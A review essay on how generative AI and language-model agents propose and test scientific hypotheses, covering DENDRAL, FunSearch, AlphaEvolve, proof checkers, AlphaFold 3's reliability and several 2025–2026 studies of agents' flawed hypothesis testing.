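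These results are weak evidence for any ranking of the methods. The 180 runs covered only two problems, one of them with two random starting points, and a language model judged what was feasible. Rodríguez Álvarez acknowledges this circularity and concludes only that speculation is more valuable when something constrains it. A language model acting as critic can supply some constraint, but it may make the same mistakes as the generator.

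### Programs that generate and test

Generating candidates and testing them is much older than language models. DENDRAL, a program that researchers at Stanford University began in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and records the fragments' masses. DENDRAL first used rules from chemists to decide which groups of atoms the molecule was likely to contain. It then listed the structures that fitted the chemical formula and those rules, predicted how each would break, and compared the predictions with the measurements.

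If the rules show that a molecule with the formula C₅H₁₀O is a ketone, three structures remain. Ketones have a carbon atom in the middle of the chain joined to an oxygen atom. They tend to break next to that carbon atom, so chemists can predict the masses of the main fragments.

| Candidate | Main fragments expected at mass |
|---|---|
| Pentan-2-one | 43 and 71 |
| Pentan-3-one | 57 |
| 3-Methylbutan-2-one | 43 and 71 |

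A strong signal at 57, with little at 43 or 71, leaves only pentan-3-one. Signals at 43 and 71 would leave two candidates, and DENDRAL would need finer details to choose between them. It did not assert that the rejected structures were correct, so nobody would call them hallucinations. It could also list every candidate if the rules had reduced the number enough. Without such rules, the number grows quickly with the size of the molecule. Ten carbon atoms and 22 hydrogen atoms can form 75 structures, and 20 carbon atoms and 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319.

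FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, uses a language model to generate candidates because there are too many to list. One of its problems is to choose as many points as possible from a grid whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, without any three lying on a line. Lines wrap around from 2 to 0. In two dimensions, the limit is four of the nine points. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and mathematicians do not know the limit.

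In FunSearch, researchers write a program that adds points one at a time, and the language model writes the part that decides which point to try next. Another program runs the result, discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules, and otherwise records how many points it found. The language model then receives some of the best versions so far and writes a new one. After a very large number of attempts, the system found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, while the largest set known before had 496.

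Checking such a set is easy. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program only has to confirm, for each of 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set. Most of the programs the language model wrote were useless, but they did no harm because nobody had to rely on them without checking.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same method to longer programs and a wider range of problems. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The standard shortcut, which Volker Strassen discovered in 1969, takes seven multiplications for 2 × 2 tables and therefore 7 × 7, or 49, for 4 × 4 tables. Here too, anyone can confirm AlphaEvolve's answer by working through the algebra.

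In mathematics more generally, a proof checker can do the testing. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. If a language model makes up a plausible step that doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never gives a negative result, so Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. Somebody who overlooked this could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A person therefore still has to check the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

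### What the test contributes and what the generator must know

A little probability shows how the two parts depend on each other. Let p be the share of candidates that are true, s the chance that a true candidate passes the test, and f the chance that a false one passes. The share of passing candidates that are true is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table assumes that every true candidate passes.

| Share of candidates that are true | True among those that pass, if 5% of false ones pass | True among those that pass, if 0.1% of false ones pass |
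|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 98% |
| 3 in 10 | 90% | 99.8% |

With a proof checker, f is practically zero, so even a very poor generator does not lead anyone to accept a false theorem. Laboratory tests let some false candidates through, so the quality of the generator affects how much scientists can trust a positive result. This is one reason to repeat experiments like the one on drug pairs, where only a first result supported the highest-scoring pair.

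The generator's quality also determines whether the search is practical. If a fraction p of the candidates is true, finding a true one takes 1/p tests on average. When one candidate in a million is true, the search takes about 17 minutes on a computer that runs each test in a thousandth of a second, but more than 2,700 years in a laboratory where each test takes a day.

Even fast tests are not enough if the candidates are generated at random. With 100 symbols to choose from, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 200 characters, and almost none of them is a working program. FunSearch could succeed because the language model had learned to write code that usually runs, and because researchers had supplied the rest of the program. The score also let the search improve step by step, since a program that finds 490 points is a better one to build on than a program that finds 400. Guesses at a stranger's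 birthday cannot improve this way, because a wrong date does not show how far off it is unless somebody who knows the answer says so.

A discovery by a system that combines a language model with a test is not by itself evidence that the language model has a model of the world, because a good enough test can make up for poor candidates. Better evidence comes from comparing the language model's candidates, before any selection, with candidates from a simpler source. GPT-4o's candidates did better in such a comparison on relations between genes, chemicals and diseases, but the trial of drug pairs didn't include one. Even a better success rate shows only that the language model has useful information, which could take the form of heuristics.

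### AlphaFold 3 and the dispute about reliability

Scientists often rely on the output of a generative system without testing each result, especially when tests are expensive. Rathkopf's main example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules. It is not a language model, but it also generates outputs by sampling from what it has learned. Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape and change with their surroundings. AlphaFold 3 sometimes gives these disordered regions a compact fold that does not exist.

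Its developers reduced the problem during training by adding predictions from an earlier system, which showed disordered regions as long, loose loops. This made invented folds less common but did not eliminate them. AlphaFold 3 therefore also produces many candidate structures for each molecule and ranks them. The ranking draws on three kinds of information:

- A separate part of the network estimates how far each candidate is from the true structure. It learned to do this by comparing the system's predictions with structures that scientists had measured.
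- A penalty lowers the rank of candidates in which the atoms of different chains overlap, because real atoms cannot do so.
- A bonus raises the rank of candidates that leave more of the protein exposed to the surrounding liquid, because disordered regions tend to be exposed.

The highest-ranked structure comes with a confidence score for the neighbourhood of each atom, so a biologist can rely on one part and be cautious about another. In the developers' tests on data they had not used for training, choosing from more candidates led to more accurate structures, and low confidence scores identified disordered regions.

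Rathkopf uses this case to argue against a view he attributes to the philosopher Eamon Duede, that AI systems in science serve discovery and not justification. On this view, a system's outputs only suggest what to investigate, and scientists should not believe them before testing them. If that is right, nobody needs to show that the system is reliable, much as nobody needs to show that dreams are reliable before testing an idea from one.

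Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification are hard to separate in practice, because scientists decide which suggestions to pursue partly by judging how reliable the source is. He thinks reliability belongs to the whole workflow, which includes the ranking, the confidence scores and the scientists who interpret them. A workflow can be reliable even if its generator hallucinates. On this account, a biologist can gain knowledge from a prediction before anyone has tested it.

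Duede's view fits FunSearch well, since a program checks every candidate and the generator's error rate affects only how much computing the search takes. It fits less well when scientists can test only a few candidates. In an invented example, a laboratory can run only 20 tests. If one candidate in 1,000 is true, the laboratory has a 2 per cent chance of testing a true one. If a filter raises the share to one in 20, the chance is 64 per cent. So even scientists who want only suggestions have reason to care how reliable they are. Duede could accept this and still insist that a promising candidate is not yet knowledge. Rathkopf has the stronger case where a workflow has a measured record on similar problems, as AlphaFold 3 does.

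Another method is to rely on the outputs as a set instead of filtering them individually. SEEDS, a weather-forecasting system that Rathkopf also discusses, starts from a few conventional forecasts and generates hundreds more. One of them might combine a temperature and an air pressure that are each plausible but cannot occur together. The developers could not rule this out for individual forecasts, so they relied on the whole set, typically 512 forecasts, in which one bad forecast has little effect. They compared the resulting probabilities with past weather data that they had set aside. This works only if the bad forecasts are fairly rare and do not all err in the same direction. Language models that produce similar ideas may share the same errors, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent scientists.

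Rathkopf accepts that his argument has an important limit, because such workflows depend on mature knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold 3's designers could favour exposed structures because biochemists already knew how disordered regions behave, and they could test the confidence scores because other scientists had spent decades measuring proteins. Bao and colleagues' ratings are consistent with this limit. Scientists rated machine hypotheses lower for novelty, feasibility and probability in social science than in any other field, and Bao and colleagues suggest this is because theories there are more contested. Where nobody has the knowledge to build a filter, scientists can still use a model's outputs as suggestions, but they have to test each one before relying on it.

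## Whether language-model agents test and revise their own hypotheses

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools. It can request a measurement or run a simulation, read the result and choose its next step. If agents can do some of the testing, scientists don't have to test every machine-generated idea by hand. But an agent can guess or remember a correct answer without testing its ideas well, so several groups have studied the steps agents take to reach their answers.

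### What agents do with evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. In others, the agent has to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions are in a solution or how a network of resistors is wired.

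The researchers tested three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds. A scaffold is the program that runs the model in a loop, passes on its tool calls and adds the results to the conversation. With the ReAct scaffold, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, while with the other it requests tools in a fixed format. The agents did well on procedural tasks when they had detailed guidance, but no combination of model and scaffold reached 60 per cent on the hardest versions of the tasks of identifying ions and identifying molecules.

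The researchers studied the reasoning in the written records, or traces, of 626 ReAct runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, it linked related steps, such as a hypothesis to its test or to a revised version of the hypothesis. A program then searched for patterns such as untested claims, which are hypotheses with no link to a test, and ignored evidence, which is evidence with no link to any later step. The table shows the percentage of traces that contain each pattern.

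| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Beliefs never updated | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Some claim untested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Belief revised after a refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that current agents carry out scientific procedures without reasoning scientifically, and that tests which score only the final answer cannot detect this.

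### A contradiction that changed nothing

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. One of these was a proton NMR spectrum, in which hydrogen atoms produce signals. The position of a signal depends on the atoms' surroundings, and its size shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it. The trace ends with these steps:

1. The agent's hypothesis was that the molecule was the isopropyl ester of 2-(dimethylamino)benzoic acid.
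2. As a test, it simulated the spectrum of that ester.
3. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms at position 1.46. The measured spectrum had a signal from only three, at 1.43.
4. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester."
5. It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations are approximate.

A failed prediction can be the fault of the method, and an approximate simulation does explain the small difference in position. It doesn't explain the discrepancy in the number of hydrogen atoms, because that number follows directly from the structure: an isopropyl group has two identical groups of three. The agent also didn't try another structure before it answered.

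### How far to trust the percentages

The figure of 68 per cent is the share of traces in which agents ignored at least one piece of evidence, not the share of evidence they ignored. If an agent gathers ten results and has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking each one, about 65 per cent of its traces will contain an overlooked result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best scores, also made the most tool calls, so its high rate of ignored evidence may partly reflect how much it gathered.

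A more serious problem is that several of the failures consist of missing links, so any link the labelling model left out could make the agent's reasoning look worse. The model was instructed to leave out a link if it was uncertain, and it was given only a short stretch of each trace at a time. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with the model's labelling 95.7 per cent of the time, but they seem to have judged the labels and links it produced, which is a weak check on those it left out.

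One published example shows how much the labels depend on judgement. An agent obtained a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, and it was labelled as ignoring the list. The label is defensible, because the molecule the agent tried next has the wrong chemical formula and so cannot have been on the list. But the agent had written that it was looking back at the list to focus on one type of molecule.

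The pattern "beliefs never updated" also includes runs in which the first hypothesis was right or the task hardly needed a hypothesis. Agents ignored evidence in 82 per cent of traces on procedural tasks, compared with 60 per cent on tasks where they had to find something hidden. Written reasoning also may not match the computation that produced the answer, since a model could use a result without mentioning it or mention one that had no effect.

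Ríos-García and colleagues contrast the agents with what a human practitioner would do, but their main results include no human group. People also neglect evidence. Most of Wason's students announced a wrong rule after too few tests. The scientists whom Dunbar's team studied usually blamed the method first when a result surprised them, but they then followed up most of the surprising results, unlike the agent with the ester. Nobody has labelled scientists' reasoning in the same way, so we cannot tell from the percentages how much worse the agents are than people.

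Some of the evidence does not depend on the labels. The researchers gave agents the first steps of an earlier successful run and let them continue. One or two steps were enough to improve results on procedural tasks. The agents improved at identifying ions and molecules, and at planning how to synthesise a molecule, only when they received nearly the whole run. They apparently could not build on a good start when the task required them to interpret what they found.

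### False results in a long inquiry

In *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026), an agent works through the questions that a published neuroscience paper investigated. It proposes a topic and a study, receives the result, and decides whether to repeat the study, explore another topic or draw a conclusion. The environment sometimes replaces the true result with a plausible false one. The agent gets credit for noticing if it immediately asks to repeat the study.

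Cui also showed models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right only about half the time. During the inquiry, agents sometimes chose to repeat an even smaller share of the false results. Cui calls this an erosion of critical judgement, and suggests that keeping track of a long inquiry leaves agents less capacity to doubt the latest result.

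The comparison does not establish this, because the two tasks are different. A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random will reject half the false results, but an agent that rarely repeats studies will repeat few false ones, however good its judgement. A hypothetical agent that repeated 30 of 100 false results and 2 of 100 true ones would decide correctly in 128 of 200 cases, which is better than chance, even though it would catch fewer false results than random answers would. Cui reports that agents almost never repeated studies with true results. They could therefore tell true from false to some extent, but were reluctant to act on it. The experiment also did not vary the length of the inquiry separately from the type of question.

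The findings still matter in practice, because a false result does the same harm whether an agent fails to notice it or notices it but does not act. In tests of 2025 models on 30 papers, even the best model explored only 35 per cent of the topics. All but one of the models did worse on papers published after their training data ended, which suggests that they relied partly on knowledge of the published findings. Cui reports no human scores for comparison.

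### Language models on Wason's task

Wason's experiment allows a closer comparison with people. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models three numbers that fitted a hidden rule. On each of its 45 turns, a model guessed the rule, proposed three more numbers and learned whether they fitted.

The starting numbers always fitted several rules. For example, 79, 43 and 31 are all prime, all positive and in descending order. A model that guesses "all prime" when the rule is "all positive" makes the same mistake as Wason's students if it tests only primes, because every test will fit both rules. Like Wason, the researchers calculated the ratio of tests that conflicted with the current guess to tests that agreed with it.

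They also tried two kinds of instruction that help people. One was to pick a property of the model's last set of numbers and propose a set with the opposite property. The other used the DAX and MED version of Wason's task, which has two rules to find. The table shows four of the 11 combinations of model and reasoning mode.

| Model | Conflicting tests per agreeing test | Found the rule | Told to try opposites | Told to find two rules |
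|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11% | 16% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 0.50 | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.14 | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Without extra instructions, the models made between 0.14 and 0.72 conflicting tests for each agreeing one. Wason's students made 1.79 if the first rule they announced was right and 0.24 if it was wrong, so most of the models tested more like the second group. Eventually 21 of the 29 students found the rule, about the same proportion as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is rough because the models faced different rules and could guess on every turn, whereas Wason told his students to announce a rule only when they were highly confident.

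Models that made more conflicting tests tended to succeed more often, but this may not be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B succeeded more often with reasoning even though it made fewer conflicting tests. The abstract reports that the extra instructions raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent, which matches the average for the six combinations that used reasoning. The other five averaged 19 per cent both with and without the instructions.

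### A program that controls false positives

A scaffold can also require an agent to test its hypothesis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, POPPER. Given a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", POPPER starts from the null hypothesis that the gene does not. One agent identifies something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, and designs a test of it. Another language model rejects tests that are not relevant enough to the hypothesis. A second agent then analyses existing data and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect.

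POPPER then converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. It multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable rate of false positives. If α is 10 per cent, the product must reach 10. The published example fits κ = 0.5, and the table fills in the intermediate values on that basis.

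| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein binds to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as genes in that pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Genetic variants that affect ZAP70 also affect that pathway | none obtained | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare mutations in ZAP70 go with changes in immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.8 |

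If there is no effect, an e-value averages at most 1, so multiplying e-values is like repeatedly staking all one's money on fair bets. A gambler who starts with one pound has at most a one in ten chance of reaching ten pounds, no matter when she stops. POPPER can therefore keep adding tests until it has enough evidence, without raising the false-positive rate above 10 per cent.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of hypotheses. POPPER accepted 8 to 10 per cent of the false hypotheses and 58 to 64 per cent of the true ones. The same model in an ordinary ReAct scaffold accepted 38 per cent of the true hypotheses in one set, but only 1 and 2 per cent in the other two. Nine computational biologists had error rates similar to POPPER's on one set and took almost ten times as long. The group was too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy.

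The guarantee holds only if each test follows from the null hypothesis, which is not always the case. Two genes may be active in the same tissues because immune cells use both, even if neither regulates the other. A test for shared activity could then give a small p-value, which would count as evidence for the false hypothesis that one gene regulates the other. The researchers made their false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which removes this kind of accidental association along with any real effect, so the error rates they measured may be lower than those on real data.

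POPPER also departs from Karl Popper's recommendation by trying to refute the null hypothesis instead of the proposed one, so a successful refutation supports the proposed hypothesis. A failed test lowers the product, but POPPER never concludes that the proposed hypothesis is false.

### A record of beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, let an agent reject its own hypotheses. Their Hypothesis Evolution Protocol has the agent record each hypothesis in a register, with a probability that it is true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence, and before using a computed result as evidence, it must certify that the result is reliable. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or less. It can refine or merge hypotheses only after it has some evidence about them.

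The researchers asked agents which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors for various compounds, and why. In one run, an agent gave a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on the arrangement of electrons. Evidence lowered this to 0.14, and the agent marked the explanation as refuted. It then proposed a refined version with a probability of 0.58. After that fell to 0.18, the agent looked for a different explanation.

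Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three runs in which GPT-5.5 used the protocol with three in which it made and revised plans instead. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its relevant steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent using the protocol updated a belief after 78 per cent of the steps in which it recorded evidence. This is a large difference in what the agents recorded, but it is partly a result of the study's design, because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording probabilities. Takahara and Mizoguchi do not show that the protocol made the answers more accurate.

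The agent also assigns the probabilities and judges its own evidence. Every hypothesis that it initially gave a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Those hypotheses may have been good, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge.

### Whether the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variance in success, compared with 41.4 per cent for the model's reasoning ability. They conclude that better scaffolds alone will not repair agents' reasoning. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, both of which keep adding messages to one conversation. The 1.5 per cent reflects only the choice between those two, and a very different scaffold could have a larger effect.

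POPPER raised the share of true interleukin-2 hypotheses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 1 to 58 per cent, which suggests that such a scaffold can matter a great deal. The results also depend heavily on the model. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78 per cent of the false hypotheses in the same set, despite the statistical safeguard. Takahara and Mizoguchi also found differences between models. With their protocol, GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on every hypothesis or explicitly shelved it, but GPT-5.4-mini left 36 per cent open. In one run, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

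### Unpublished research questions

More recent models still have trouble when nobody has reduced the problem to a fixed series of tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents that used Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, computing power, web access and $3,000 to spend on using the model. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

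The agents did all the programming without help, but the reviewers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed ideas much like the original authors' and then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They did reject hypotheses, but on evidence too weak to justify doing so. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, even though they finished with time left and more than half their model budget unspent.

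AI reviewers examined the agents' drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their existing findings, much like the student in Wason's experiment who reworded a rule after hearing that it was wrong.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues did not ask other researchers to answer the same questions in six days. They repeated one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further trials with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

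### Where a refutation is kept

When an agent finds that a hypothesis is false, the finding usually stays in its prompt. A language model's output depends on its weights and the text it receives, and reading a result changes only the text. If an agent tests the idea that mussels keep to the tides of their home shore and finds it false, the same model is as likely to propose the idea in a new conversation the next day as it was before the test. Ríos-García and colleagues ran their agents with nothing carried over between tasks.

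An agent may lose the evidence against its hypothesis even within one conversation. When a conversation grew too long for the model, the agents' scaffolds cut earlier messages to 100 characters, except those the model had written. An agent could therefore still have its full hypothesis in the prompt after most of the result that contradicted it had been cut. A model may also fail to use a refutation that remains in the prompt, as when GPT-4 suggested a pair of drugs that had already failed.

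The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol stores an agent's notes and never deletes an entry, so both the agent and a human researcher can look up why the agent rejected a hypothesis. But the notes are outside the model, so they can influence its output only if the agent reads them back into its prompt.

Developers can also change a model's weights. Jhaveri and colleagues trained models on examples in which the extra instructions had led to better tests. The models then tested better without the instructions, both on Wason's task and on a different rule-discovery task, and became better at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics. This training gave them a more general habit of testing, but it did not teach them that any particular scientific hypothesis was false. To teach them that, someone would have to include the failed result in later training data. Bao and colleagues suspect that such data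 contain few negative results because journals seldom publish them.

A scientist can learn from a single failed experiment while she works and remember what she learned without rereading the result. The lesson can also change what she expects in other experiments and which ideas occur to her next. People do forget, and they rely on notebooks and published papers, but an agent with fixed weights has to find the failure in its prompt or notes every time it matters.
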